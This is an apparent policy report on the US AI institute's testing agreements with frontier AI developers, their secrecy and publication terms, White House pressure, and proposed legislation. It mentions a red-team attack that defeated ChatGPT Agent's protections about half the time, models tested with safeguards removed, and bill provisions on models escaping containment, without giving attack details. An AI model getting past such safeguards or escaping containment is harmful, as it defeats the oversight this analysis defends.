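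Readers can most easily check whether the laboratory has published anything. NIH regards publication as fundamental to its mission, and its CRADA policy allows only reasonable confidentiality and brief delays. A useful report describes the method and results in enough detail for another specialist to criticise them, and it comes out while readers can still act on it. An announcement of a signed agreement is not evidence of results, and neither is an agency's total output. NIST's staff published 985 peer-reviewed papers in fiscal 2024, but that figure covers all of the agency's research, with and without collaborators.

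Use of the results by somebody outside the agreement is more telling. One of the better examples comes from the Institute for Telecommunication Sciences, a Commerce Department laboratory. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) wanted commercial wireless networks to share a band of radio frequencies with military radar, which required equipment that could detect the radar and keep the networks from interfering with it. The laboratory tested companies' equipment under CRADAs with them and published its procedures for testing the sensors that detect the radar. NIST credits the test reports with enabling the FCC to authorise the first commercial services in September 2019. The FCC allowed full service in 2020 and auctioned licences in the band for $4.6 billion.

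The auction price reflects the value of the frequencies, not the return on the CRADAs, and NIST was presenting a success story. But the FCC needed the tests to make its decision, and a company whose equipment failed could not simply ignore the result. A licence is weaker evidence of use, as the three inventions Bristol-Myers Squibb licensed from NIH show.

Money and staff time can show how much the laboratory depends on its partner. NIH's policy mentions the share of a laboratory's resources that comes from CRADAs, and the number of agreements an investigator or laboratory has with one company. Outsiders seldom have these figures, but they can often find out whether the laboratory also works with the company's rivals, as NIH did with Taxotere. A laboratory that does would be harmed less by losing any one partner.

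The hardest thing to judge is whether the laboratory is free to report bad news. An agreement that gives it the right to publish helps, but scientists may not use that right if they fear the company will leave. The best evidence is that the laboratory has already published an unfavourable finding about a collaborator's product, in a report that names the company and appeared without a long delay. If every published result is favourable, the products may be good, or the laboratory may be withholding other results. An outsider can ask how many tests the laboratory has completed and how many it has published. The laboratory could usually answer without revealing a trade secret, and a large gap would need an explanation.

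## What is known of the AI institute's agreements with developers

By May 2026 the US AI institute had completed more than 40 evaluations of AI models but had published reports on only a few. Its agreements with the developers might explain why, but outsiders cannot check, because NIST has announced the agreements without releasing their texts. No text appears to have become public through a FOIA request or through Congress either. A few points about the terms are clear from the announcements, and some others are clear from the law.

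### The agreements by date

NIST has not described all of the institute's agreements in the same terms:

| Date of announcement | Partner | NIST's name for it | Stated purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 August 2024 | OpenAI and Anthropic | Memorandum of understanding with each company | Access to major new models before and after release; joint research on risks and ways to reduce them |
| 27 March 2026 | OpenMined | CRADA | Research on testing AI while data, models or test questions stay confidential |
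| 5 May 2026 | Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI | "Agreements" | Testing before and after release; research on capabilities and security |
| 5 May 2026 | Earlier partners | "Renegotiated" partnerships | To reflect the commerce secretary's directives and the AI Action Plan |

Under the 2024 memoranda, NIST also planned to work with the British institute to suggest safety improvements to both companies. According to SC Media, Anthropic had already let the British institute test an earlier version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release, and the institute shared the results with its American counterpart.

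NIST's May 2026 announcement, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, mentions the renegotiation in one sentence. NIST did not name the companies, but it had previously announced agreements with only two developers, OpenAI and Anthropic. The parties must have settled the new terms after the AI Action Plan came out in July 2025. NIST has not explained what changed, or whether the new agreements are still memoranda of understanding (MOUs). Its 2026 slides list frontier developers among the institute's MOU partners, so the new agreements may also be memoranda, but the slides could refer to the older ones.

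The OpenMined agreement is the only one in the table that NIST calls a CRADA. OpenMined makes software for computing on private data, including PySyft, and does not build frontier models. Its software could be useful when a developer does not want to share its model or NIST does not want to share its test questions. NIST expects research under the agreement to inform voluntary standards for measuring AI systems, including their effect on workers' productivity.

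The difference in names is weak evidence about the developers' agreements. The institute clearly knows how to make a CRADA and announce it as one, and less than six weeks later it announced three "agreements" without using the term. But the OpenMined announcement was a short technical notice and the other was a press release, in which a press office might easily leave out a legal term. The developers' agreements could be memoranda, CRADAs or something else that NIST's founding law permits. (The institute also has an MOU with the General Services Administration, the government's purchasing agency, on evaluating AI before agencies buy it. That one could not be a CRADA, because both parties are federal.)

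As of 5 December 2026, NIST's list of AI news included no later agreement with a developer. There may be a separate one with OpenAI. Protect Democracy, a non-profit, is suing four federal agencies under FOIA, and its *Complaint* (2026) alleges that OpenAI privately agreed in late June 2026 to limit its most advanced models to partners the government had vetted. The allegation is made "on information and belief", which means the plaintiff believes it but does not know it first-hand. The alleged deal concerns who may use the models, and the complaint does not connect it to the institute's testing.

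### What the May 2026 agreements allow

According to NIST, the agreements of May 2026 provide for the following:

- The institute can test a model before its release, assess it again afterwards and carry out related research.
- Developers frequently supply models with reduced safeguards, or with none.
- Evaluators from across the government may take part.
- Testing can take place in classified settings.

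A model with reduced safeguards lets testers measure capabilities that refusals would otherwise hide. If the ordinary version refuses to explain how to break into a bank's network, the testers can't tell whether it is capable of doing so, and users may later find a way around the refusal. But the version with reduced safeguards is also more dangerous to lend. NIST has not disclosed whether developers deliver a copy or only give the testers access over a network. NIST would have to guard a copy against theft, while remote access could let the developer see every question the testers ask.

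Evaluators from other agencies bring knowledge that NIST lacks, for example about weapons. They regularly give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, which the institute convenes and which includes members from the Departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security, among others. Under a separate memorandum between the Energy and Commerce Departments (U.S. Department of Energy, 2024), staff from the Energy Department's laboratories take part in joint AI work, and NIST and the laboratories can exchange information as that work requires.

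NIST's CRADA template would forbid NIST to share a developer's secrets in this way without written consent. If the developers' agreements protect their information similarly, those agreements must also contain some form of consent to sharing. The public does not know how far that consent goes. For example, a developer might let a Defense Department specialist judge its model's answers but not want her to share them with colleagues who plan cyber operations.

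In a classified setting, testers can compare a model's answers with secret information, such as an undisclosed flaw in widely used software. The results may then be classified too. If they are, the developer's engineers would need security clearances to read about faults in their own model, and NIST could not publish the results even if the agreement allowed it.

NIST says that developers "frequently" provide models with fewer safeguards, that other agencies "may" participate, and that the agreements "support" classified testing. This wording does not establish that a developer must submit any particular model, or that a classified test has taken place.

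### What the terms might be

On most of the subjects that a CRADA settles, NIST has disclosed little or nothing:

| Subject | Documented | Implied by law | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ownership | Nothing | Work that NIST staff write alone has no US copyright; the statutory option on a licence applies only to a CRADA | Who may use jointly written tests; whether developers may train on NIST's questions |
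| Secrecy | The agreements support information-sharing, and other agencies may take part | FOIA's business exemption and the Trade Secrets Act cover the developer's secrets; the five-year rule covers NIST's own findings only under a CRADA | What NIST promised to keep confidential, and for how long |
| Publication | NIST published a report on one model from each company in 2024 | NIST may not publish classified results or the developer's trade secrets | Whether a developer can review, delay or veto a report |
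| Funding | The institute receives $10 million a year; developers provide models | A CRADA would let developers pay for NIST's work | Whether any developer contributes money, staff or computing time |
| Exit | NIST calls its agreements with developers voluntary | Either side could leave a non-binding memorandum at any time | Any notice period; what happens to models and data afterwards |

The legal form affects nearly every row, so the most useful fact NIST could release is whether the agreements are CRADAs. It could probably release much more. The Energy Department published the text of its memorandum with Commerce, and an agreement with a company can usually be released with a few passages removed, as NIST's CRADA with Ligado was.

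The 2024 reports show that the original memoranda did not ban publication altogether. But each company may have approved the report on its own model, so NIST was not necessarily free to publish whatever it liked. The renegotiated terms could be stricter or looser.

Developers may find it hard in practice to use their right to leave. According to Protect Democracy, on 12 June 2026 another part of the Commerce Department gave Anthropic 90 minutes to comply with an export-control directive, and Anthropic suspended access to two models worldwide. The department lifted the controls on 30 June. The complaint does not link the directive to the institute's testing, but a company considering withdrawing from a voluntary agreement with NIST would have to consider that NIST's parent department has shown it can interrupt a developer's business.

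### More than 40 evaluations, a handful of reports

The institute's main public reports on named models are these:

| Published | Model | Agreement with the developer |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Yes |
| December 2024 | OpenAI's o1 | Yes |
| 30 September 2025 | Several DeepSeek models | None announced |
| 1 May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | None announced |
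| Mid-2026 | Kimi K3, jointly with the British institute | None announced |

The institute published its two reports on American models within weeks of the models' release, too late to inform a debate about whether to release them but soon enough for customers to use the findings. The later reports all concern Chinese models. DeepSeek's models are open-weight, so anyone can download and run them, and the institute needed no permission to test them or publish the results. It compared DeepSeek V4 Pro with other models on nine widely used public benchmarks, in subjects from cybersecurity to mathematics. Some American models appear in the institute's recent reports, but only for comparison.

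If NIST's count of more than 40 evaluations covers only tests under agreements, the public has seen reports on fewer than one in 20 of them. The share of models with a public report may be higher, because NIST has not said what counts as one evaluation and might count a cyber test and a biology test of the same model as two. Some of the models were also still unreleased in May 2026, and a developer could fairly object to a public report on a product it had not announced.

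If developers could veto publication, the result would be roughly this pattern, with reports on Chinese models and none on American ones. A right to object would have the same effect if NIST wanted to avoid disputes with companies that can withdraw. But the renegotiated terms cannot explain the whole gap, because they date from after July 2025 and the institute had published no reports on an American model since December 2024. Both 2024 reports appeared under the earlier memoranda, so if those agreements caused the first part of the gap, a company or NIST must have started to use them differently.

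Security is a good reason to withhold some of the institute's findings, such as the prompts that get past a safeguard, but a weaker reason to withhold a score or the fact that a test took place. The institute published serious weaknesses in DeepSeek's models, even though attackers could read about them too. It might reply that users of a downloadable model need a warning because nobody can repair every copy, whereas an American developer can fix its own service quietly. That would justify withholding the results until the repair is made, but not for a year afterwards.

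The institute is short of money and leadership. Its $10 million budget is about an eighth of its British counterpart's, and it has lost staff, according to an Associated Press story published by ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Collin Burns, a former Anthropic employee, reportedly lasted four days as director before officials pushed him out (Axios, *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*, 2026). His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after three months without giving a reason (Collins, *Trump's head of AI safety agency just resigned*, 2026). The head of NIST has been acting director since.

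A small staff might well test many models and write up few, which helps explain the low number of reports. But a staff shortage would also limit reports on Chinese models, and the institute still produced those. The shortage therefore doesn't explain the choice of models, unless reports on American ones take much more work because the developer has to review them.

Evidence of political influence is more direct from June 2026 onwards. The Wall Street Journal reported on 9 June that Trump administration officials had told the institute to pause its public reports while they carried out a new executive order on AI. The Journal's report, which Gizmodo summarised in *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, relied on unnamed sources. One of the officials was Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, whose White House office coordinates cybersecurity policy. The instruction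 to pause came amid concern that advanced models could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, so security was part of the motive. There was also a dispute over responsibilities, since some officials thought the executive order gave a new group work that the institute was already doing.

Senator Budd, a Republican from North Carolina, wrote to Cairncross and another White House official on 26 June, asking them to let the institute publish its research "to the extent possible" (Budd, 2026). He praised its reports for showing how Chinese models compared with American ones and for warning businesses about DeepSeek's flaws. His letter suggests that those reports were easier to publish than others because criticism of DeepSeek supports the administration's policy of competing with China, while criticism of an American model could embarrass a company that the administration wants to succeed.

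The institute's pause in publishing seems to apply mainly to reports on American models. The Associated Press described it a little too broadly in November, when it reported that the institute had stopped publishing its research. On NIST's news list, a joint exercise with the British institute, probably the Kimi K3 assessment, appears several items after the consortium's relaunch on 29 May, so it most likely came out during the pause. The institute has also published general guidance under its new name, including a draft, open for comment until February 2027, on measuring how much AI improves people's performance.

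The White House directive is therefore the best explanation for the period since June 2026, whatever the terms of the agreements. The 18 months before that are harder to explain, because reluctant developers and an administration more interested in Chinese models would each have led to the same few reports. To tell these explanations apart, outsiders would need to see the agreements' publication clauses or find a case in which NIST drafted a report and someone stopped it.

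### What OpenAI and Anthropic have published

The companies have made some of the institute's findings public. On 25 September 2025, NIST (2025) highlighted blog posts in which OpenAI and Anthropic described security improvements made because of tests by the institute and its British counterpart.

OpenAI reported that the institute had found two previously unknown flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that carries out tasks on a computer for its user. The institute's testers built a demonstration attack that got past the product's protections about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day, according to brainai-pro's *OpenAI partners with US CAISI and UK AISI to strengthen AI safety* (2025), a summary of the company's post. The collaboration also included attempts to defeat OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse.

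This is the best public evidence that the testing makes products safer. An attack that works half the time on an agent with access to someone's accounts exposes a serious flaw, and the institute found it before an attacker made it public. The quick repair also supports the case for voluntary testing, since OpenAI had good reason to act on the finding and needed no order to do so.

The posts are much weaker evidence about the institute's other work. A company is most likely to describe a flaw it has already fixed, because the story reflects well on everyone involved. Readers cannot learn from such posts whether the testers found flaws that the company could not fix or chose not to. They also cannot compare developers, because each chooses what to disclose and when. A short statement from NIST on how many serious flaws it had reported, and how many of them developers had fixed, would provide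 much of the missing information without revealing how to exploit the flaws.

### The undisclosed framework of August 2026

President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026, which led to the pause, also called for a voluntary framework within 60 days that would create another route for testing. As Protect Democracy describes the order, a developer would ask the government whether its model counted as a "covered frontier model". If it did, the developer would give the government up to 30 days of access before anyone else outside the company, and would give selected "trusted partners" early access.

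A separate, classified process sets the threshold for a covered model. The order assigns that process to the Treasury secretary and the heads of the National Security Agency and the government's cybersecurity agency, according to Budd's letter. The director of the National Security Agency decides when to share the assessments with developers and researchers, so a developer could submit a model and never see the assessment. The institute's 2024 memoranda, by contrast, came with a plan to give the companies feedback.

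On 3 August a White House official announced that the framework was ready. *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* (Rozen, 2026) reports that the official did not immediately explain what the tests would measure or how the government would report the results. Anthropic received an invitation to a White House meeting about the tests the next day. The official said the framework was unclassified but that this did not mean the White House would "broadcast" it to everyone, according to Axios, as quoted by Protect Democracy.

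Four days later, Protect Democracy requested the text, the names of the companies taking part and the legal authority for the framework in its *Freedom of Information Act Request for Records Relating to Federal Oversight* (2026). It sued on 1 September. The government soon produced 132 pages, which Marcus (2026) reviewed in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, finding nearly everything of substance blacked out. By early November the administration had declined to produce key documents, despite a September agreement with the group, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

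Some of this secrecy is reasonable. A developer that knew the exact tests could train its model to do well on them, and a list of the government's worries about cyberattacks would interest foreign intelligence services. But Protect Democracy wants the rules of participation and the criteria for choosing trusted partners, and has not asked for the classified benchmarks or thresholds. The companies invited to take part have presumably seen those rules and criteria. Keeping them secret does little for security, and it means a company left off the list of trusted partners cannot find out why.

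Even a complete victory in the lawsuit might not make the institute's own agreements public. The requests concern the August framework and a related programme for sharing information about software flaws. Protect Democracy's *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026) lists the Commerce Department among the defendants, but the group sent its request to the department's export control bureau, not to NIST. Someone who wanted the 2024 memoranda or the May 2026 agreements would do better to file a separate request with NIST.

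The framework and the institute's agreements probably overlap. The institute has a role in the administration's system for testing models before release, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). A developer might therefore submit one model under two sets of terms, with different rules on who sees the results. If NIST promised to keep a finding within a small team but the framework required that team to share it, outsiders could not tell which obligation would prevail.

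### The reporting line to the White House

In October 2026 the administration was planning to move three senior officials from the institute to the White House, according to the Reuters story, which relayed another outlet's interviews with officials. They would report to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. A senior Commerce Department official said that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had invited Cairncross and Kratsios six months earlier to help manage the institute. That would have been in April, about two months before the pause on publishing.

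A month later the Associated Press cited two former government officials who said that the institute's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The former officials spoke anonymously to protect people still working there, and the story does not name the office. The White House did not answer specific questions about the institute. The two accounts may describe different stages of the same plan, or the administration may have settled for an informal arrangement because a formal transfer would be more visible.

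A White House official defended the change, blaming poor coordination with the Commerce Department and saying that the institute's leaders needed to be closer to decisions about AI. This is plausible, since a warning about a dangerous model does little good if it stays at NIST. Others told the Associated Press that being closer to the president could bring the institute more prominence and perhaps more money, which it needs. OpenAI has also asked policymakers to give the institute more funding and support.

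Critics fear that officials could soften or suppress findings to please the industry. NIST's reputation depends on its measurements being the same no matter who asked for them. A tester who reports to a political office has a reason to consider how that office will react to a result, even if nobody tells her to change it. An informal arrangement adds to this risk because it may leave no order or organisation chart for Congress or a court to examine.

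It also raises a question about the developers' information. They made their agreements with an institute inside NIST, and the provision for evaluators from across the government concerns people who help with tests. An adviser who reads the results to decide which companies get favourable treatment is not helping with tests. If the agreements resemble NIST's CRADA template, the staff would need a developer's written consent to show that developer's secrets to a White House office. The public might still be able to obtain the records under FOIA, since Protect Democracy's complaint treats both Kratsios's and Cairncross's offices as agencies subject to it, though the group's own experience with them is not encouraging.

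No one has publicly identified a finding that the White House changed. The clearest case of interference is still the directive to stop publishing. If the Commerce Department's account is right, the official who gave that directive was already helping to run the institute.

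## Writing terms for testing an unreleased model

Suppose an AI developer offers the US AI institute four weeks with an unreleased model. The institute wants to measure how much the model would help someone carry out a cyberattack or make a biological weapon. The developer wants to know that too, and would also like its engineers to work with NIST's scientists on better safeguards. Access runs from Monday 1 March to Friday 26 March 2027, NIST sends its draft report to the developer on 2 April, and the developer releases the model on 12 April. NIST's 2018 CRADA template sets some of the terms, and the parties would have to write the rest into the research plan or the appendix for exceptions.

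### One agreement or two

A test needs some distance between the developer and the testers. The developer should not see the questions in advance, and the testers should not need the developer's goodwill for their next project. Joint research needs close contact, because the engineers and scientists have to share half-finished ideas every day.

A single CRADA covering both the safeguards research and the test would weaken the test. The template requires the parties to exchange data, so the developer's engineers would be entitled to any test questions NIST wrote during the project. A dispute over the test report could also end the research, because either party may terminate the agreement immediately if the signatories cannot settle it. A scientist with five months of safeguards research left would then have a personal reason to soften the report.

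A single agreement would be quicker, though, because four people have to sign each CRADA. The institute also hardly has enough staff for two teams. Under a single agreement, testers who find a fault could tell the engineers who will fix it directly.

Two agreements are still the better choice if the research starts after the test. The first would cover the four weeks in March. The second would begin on 5 April, after NIST has sent its draft, and would use the released model from 12 April. The same scientists could then do both jobs. They might still soften the report to please their future partners, but they would finish the draft before sharing an office with those partners. Both agreements should be CRADAs, so the test plan should include some research on test methods.

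The parties would have to keep the two agreements carefully separated. Under NIST's template, a CRADA supersedes "any prior understanding" on the same subject, so the research agreement could accidentally cancel the terms of the test. Each agreement should name the other and leave it in force. If a tester thinks of a new safeguard during the test, the research agreement would treat it as a background invention and give the developer no rights in it. The simplest solution is to apply the same licensing terms to safeguards that either side conceives under either agreement.

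### Access, computing and ownership

The parties then have eight main decisions to make:

| Decision | NIST's template | Variant for the developer | Variant for public reporting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access and its length | As the research plan provides, with "reasonable efforts" | Remote access with safeguards on; developer may pause it | One fixed version, with and without safeguards; lost days added; two more weeks after release |
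| Computing | Each side lists its contributions; NIST cannot pay the developer | Developer pays up to a limit that it can revise | Developer commits a fixed amount before the test, and NIST publishes it |
| Test questions | The parties exchange any first written in the work | Developer gets every question after the test | NIST keeps its questions and shows a sample |
| A new safeguard | Inventor's employer owns it; developer has a licence option | NIST promises to seek a patent and license it exclusively | Developer declines the option; NIST lets every developer use it |
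| Other agencies | No company secrets without written consent | Named people read findings at NIST; no regulatory use | Listed agencies get the findings; any agency can get an urgent warning |
| Company review | 30 days | 90 days | 7 days for scores, 14 for the full report |
| Public statement | Either party may disclose the project's title | Agreed wording, after release | Fixed contents, on release day |
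| Withdrawal | 30 days' notice, or at once after an unresolved dispute | At once; partial results stay private | NIST may publish partial results and the date of withdrawal |

The developer has a good argument for remote access, since NIST would otherwise have to guard a copy against theft. The developer also needs to be able to cut the connection during a security incident. The parties could agree on remote access to one fixed version, with safeguards on and off so that the scores are useful to the public, and let the developer pause access only for that reason. Four weeks is 20 working days, so a five-day interruption would take up a quarter of the test unless the developer added those days at the end. With two more weeks after 12 April, NIST could check that the released version behaves the same way.

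The computing budget can affect what the test finds. Suppose NIST has 500 tasks, the model attempts each one ten times, and each attempt costs $10, for a total of $50,000. If the model does something dangerous on one attempt in 100 at a task, ten attempts have about a 10 per cent chance of revealing it. A hundred attempts at each task would raise that chance to 63 per cent but cost $500,000, a twentieth of the institute's annual budget. NIST cannot pay the developer under a CRADA, and nobody else can run the model, so in practice the developer will have to supply the computing. It can reasonably ask for a limit, since testers always want more. It should not be able to lower that limit after seeing early results, so the parties should fix the amount before 1 March.

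The developer wants to see the test questions because answer keys contain mistakes, and the report on its model will be unfair if correct answers are marked wrong. NIST wants to keep the questions secret so it can reuse them on the next company's model. If NIST writes 500 questions before the agreement begins, it could let the developer inspect 50 chosen at random and never use those 50 again. If five of them were faulty, NIST would know to check the other 450.

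An exclusive licence on a new safeguard would reward the developer for assigning good engineers to the research. With nothing to gain, it might send whoever was free. The argument for sharing is stronger when the safeguard prevents serious misuse, because a person who wants help with a pathogen will go to whichever model refuses least, so protecting one model does little to stop him. NIST could share the invention freely only if the developer declined its option. A fair bargain might give the developer a six-month head start, after which NIST could license every other developer. If a safeguard only reduces rude answers, the developer could keep an exclusive licence without much harm to anyone.

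### Secrecy, reporting and withdrawal

NIST needs the developer's consent before specialists from other agencies can help with the test. The developer may worry that an agency invited to give advice will use the findings to impose controls, which is plausible after the Commerce Department's export-control directive to Anthropic in June 2026. But a complete ban on regulatory use would be hard to defend, because it would stop the government from acting on the danger it had tested for. NIST also could not easily bind other agencies through its own contract. The parties could list the agencies that will receive findings and let NIST warn any other agency of an urgent danger.

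A longer review gives the developer more time to repair faults before attackers read about them. But under the template's 30-day review, NIST could not count on publishing before 2 May, 20 days after the release. A seven-day review of the scores would end on 9 April, in time for customers to use them in deciding whether to adopt the model. Seven days is enough to check a short table for trade secrets. The developer could have 14 days to review the full report, and up to 90 days for any passage that would help an attacker exploit an unrepaired fault. Congress may set similar deadlines. According to PolicyRisk, the FRONTIER Act, a bill discussed below, would give the largest developers 14 days to respond to an outside assessment.

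The template doesn't require either side to publish anything. A developer may prefer it that way, since a statement about one company's faults looks bad beside the silence of rivals that had no test. It could also argue that readers would mistake a statement for a government endorsement. A short statement with fixed contents would meet both objections if NIST used it for every developer. It might read:

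> From 1 to 26 March 2027, NIST tested whether version 3.1 of this model could help with cyberattacks and biological weapons, with and without its safeguards. The developer supplied $500,000 worth of computing. NIST did not have a copy of the model. NIST reported six serious faults, and the developer fixed four before release. NIST does not endorse the model.

The statement shows readers how thorough the test was, who paid for it and whether faults remain, without revealing trade secrets or methods of attack. The parties should agree on its contents before the test, when neither knows whom the statement will embarrass.

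The template requires 30 days' notice to terminate, which is longer than the four-week test, so the greater risk of an early exit comes from the disputes clause. A developer unhappy with early results could declare a dispute, refuse a joint decision and leave immediately. The parties should suspend that right during the test, except for security incidents.

If a developer withdraws partway through a test, NIST should be able to publish the results it has, describe them as incomplete, and give the date of the withdrawal with the developer's explanation. The developer could fairly object that partial results may mislead and that it may have a good reason to stop, such as a break-in. But if partial results always stayed private, a company could stop any test that was going badly. The template's list of provisions that survive termination does not include the appendix for exceptions. Unless the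 parties add the new reporting terms to that list, a developer could argue that those terms ended when it withdrew.

### The dispute over voluntary access

The developer has to agree to all of this, and some people think it will give access only under confidential terms that it finds acceptable. Chris Fall, the institute's director at the time, said the May 2026 agreements "help us scale our work in the public interest". NIST could point out that developers frequently supply models with reduced safeguards, although no federal law requires them to. President Trump has gone further. In September he and six technology companies signed an accord that calls for independent outside audits but creates no legal duties. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that he called the accord morally binding and said AI firms should police themselves. Patrick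 Hedger of NetChoice, a technology trade association, objects to mandatory audits and data sharing on the grounds that they put trade secrets at risk, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

Critics reply that a tester the company can dismiss is not independent. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, made a version of this argument about Anthropic's draft bill, which would not require evaluators to have a licence. He predicted that auditors would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point". Hashim (2026) quoted him with approval in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*. NIST doesn't sell audits, so it has no reason to compete on price. But a developer that dislikes NIST's terms can take its model to a private evaluator, and an institute with no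 models to test would struggle to justify its budget. NIST therefore faces a weaker form of the pressure on commercial auditors.

Each side can partly answer the other. Anthropic's draft would let a developer pay its evaluator only if the payment did not depend on the result. That rules out a bonus for a good score, but it doesn't stop the developer from hiring a more lenient evaluator the next year. To protect trade secrets, the FRONTIER Act would let a company require auditors to read sensitive documents on its premises and forbid them to take copies, but Hedger could still object that every additional reader is a risk.

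A company's right to dismiss its tester does less harm if the company must disclose the dismissal. Companies listed on US stock exchanges can dismiss their accountants, but they must promptly tell investors and disclose any recent disagreements with them. A withdrawal clause like the one described above would work in much the same way. It would not give NIST access to a model that the developer never offered, and the critics are right that no voluntary arrangement is enough to secure that access.

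The number of ordinary CRADAs rose only modestly after NIH dropped its pricing clause, so fears that one demanding term will drive most partners out of a programme seem exaggerated. But such a term can probably still drive away a few important partners. That matters more in AI, where only a handful of companies build frontier models, because if one of five developers withdrew, the institute would lose access to a fifth of the field.

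Nobody could predict how much revenue a company might lose under the NIH pricing clause, whereas a developer can know exactly what it is accepting when the reporting terms are a seven-day deadline and a five-sentence statement. NIH also negotiated its clause company by company, but the institute would do better to offer every developer the same reporting terms, so that no company looks worse than its rivals for accepting them. On balance, the evidence favours asking for modest, precise terms, though it can't show that developers would agree.

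### What a contract cannot fix

A contract binds only those who sign it, so it cannot help with a developer that stays away. It also can't create a new exemption from FOIA, or stop the White House from telling the institute not to publish. Congress could change all of this, and three texts from 2026 show different ways of doing so:

| Text | Access | Secrecy | Reporting |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Security and Innovation Act (H.R. 9363) | Voluntary agreements with the institute | FOIA exemption for what developers supply; no publication of it without their consent | Director may publish evaluations |
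| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Outside auditors and verifiers see unredacted records and systems | Developer may redact published reports but must give reasons; FOIA exemption for verifiers' reports | Public audit report every year; verifiers' reports to the Commerce Department at least every six months |
| Anthropic's draft | Registered evaluators check developers' models | Overrides some state laws on public disclosure | Evaluators report an imminent risk to the Commerce Department within 72 hours |

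Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the first of these, the *AI Security and Innovation Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), with four colleagues on 18 June 2026. It would establish the institute in law, but testing would remain voluntary and the institute would gain no regulatory power. Federal and state governments could not regulate a developer's related activities using information the developer had supplied. This would give developers a strong reason to take part, but it raises the same difficulty as a contractual ban on regulatory use, with wider effect.

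The bill's secrecy rule covers information "shared with or provided to" the institute's director by a developer, which FOIA already protects considerably. The rule does not clearly cover NIST's own scores, which are much more exposed to disclosure if the agreement is not a CRADA. Under the bill's consent rule, if a court decided that a model's answers were information from its developer, the company could veto their publication, and perhaps that of scores based on them. NIST's CRADA template gives the company no such general veto, so the bill might make public reporting harder. The whole section, including the secrecy rule, would expire after five years, so a developer would be wise to keep a promise of confidentiality in its contract.

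The bill also would not protect the institute from political pressure. The commerce secretary would appoint the director, who "may" publish evaluations but would not have to. A requirement to publish a minimum statement on every completed test would leave officials less room to intervene.

The House Science Committee approved the bill unanimously on 25 June. It would authorise $20 million a year, twice the institute's 2026 funding. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that Obernolte called this amount "insufficient" and proposed an amendment for $100 million, then withdrew it because nobody yet knew the right amount. He also withdrew a proposal to lift the bill's limit of 15 specialists on special pay. FedScoop reported that a broader draft from June, the Great American AI Act, would have authorised $100 million a year for three years.

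The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill from Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, would instead make outside scrutiny compulsory. Developers that spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years and have revenue above $50 million would have to hire an independent auditor every year and publish its report within 30 days of receiving it. The largest would also need a licensed verifier to judge whether their precautions were adequate. A verifier would have to describe any important limit on its access and send its report to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not negotiate the wording first.

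The act would also require some of the disclosure that a minimum statement would provide. A company releasing a frontier model would have to publish its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the extent to which a third party took part. In the fictional case, this duty would arise with the release on 12 April rather than the March test, because lending a model mainly for evaluation does not count as deployment.

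The FRONTIER Act does not fully answer critics who worry that developers can dismiss their testers, since developers would still choose and pay their verifiers. As a safeguard, the government would have to revoke the licence of any verifier that lost its independence from the industry. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), GAO would also report each year on how independent the verifiers were. The summary mentions no role for the institute, and the main powers would go to a new under secretary of commerce. Obernolte is the lead sponsor of both bills, so he presumably sees voluntary government testing and compulsory private assessment as complements. That seems right, because private verifiers cannot easily replace government specialists with access to classified information.

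Politico published Anthropic's confidential draft on 16 October 2026. Under it, evaluators would register with the Commerce Department but could certify themselves, and the department could never set standards for them. To block a dangerous model, the department would have to persuade a federal court, which would not have to defer to the department or the evaluator. The FRONTIER Act would instead let the commerce secretary suspend a model for 45 days on a preliminary finding. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, objected that the draft would require the court to consider the harm from blocking a model but not the harm from leaving it available.

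A company that once had 90 minutes to comply with a government directive understandably wants to see a judge first. The ban on setting standards is harder to defend, because the draft would also override state laws on outside evaluation. Nat Purser of AVERI, which works on AI auditing, said a law that displaces state rules should at least create a federal system "that can evolve in time". Hashim did like some provisions, including those on developers' security and on models that escape containment.

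Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied that the company had shared the draft with a few congressional offices and that it did not contain everything Anthropic wanted in law. He said the wording on state laws was "not precise enough", and Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reported that the company would rewrite it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, accepted that a circulated bill need not be a company's ideal, but thought that offering this one as a starting point was a bad sign.

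None of these texts was close to becoming law in the autumn of 2026. House committees had approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). The FRONTIER Act had been waiting in two committees since 23 July. Brett Guthrie, who chairs one of them, would not commit to a date for a vote on a bipartisan AI bill, apparently the FRONTIER Act, and said the vote might not come until the following year (Mark, 2026, *No AI regulation until next year*). The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill that has not passed by then lapses. The developer that lends its model in March will therefore probably do so under the present law.
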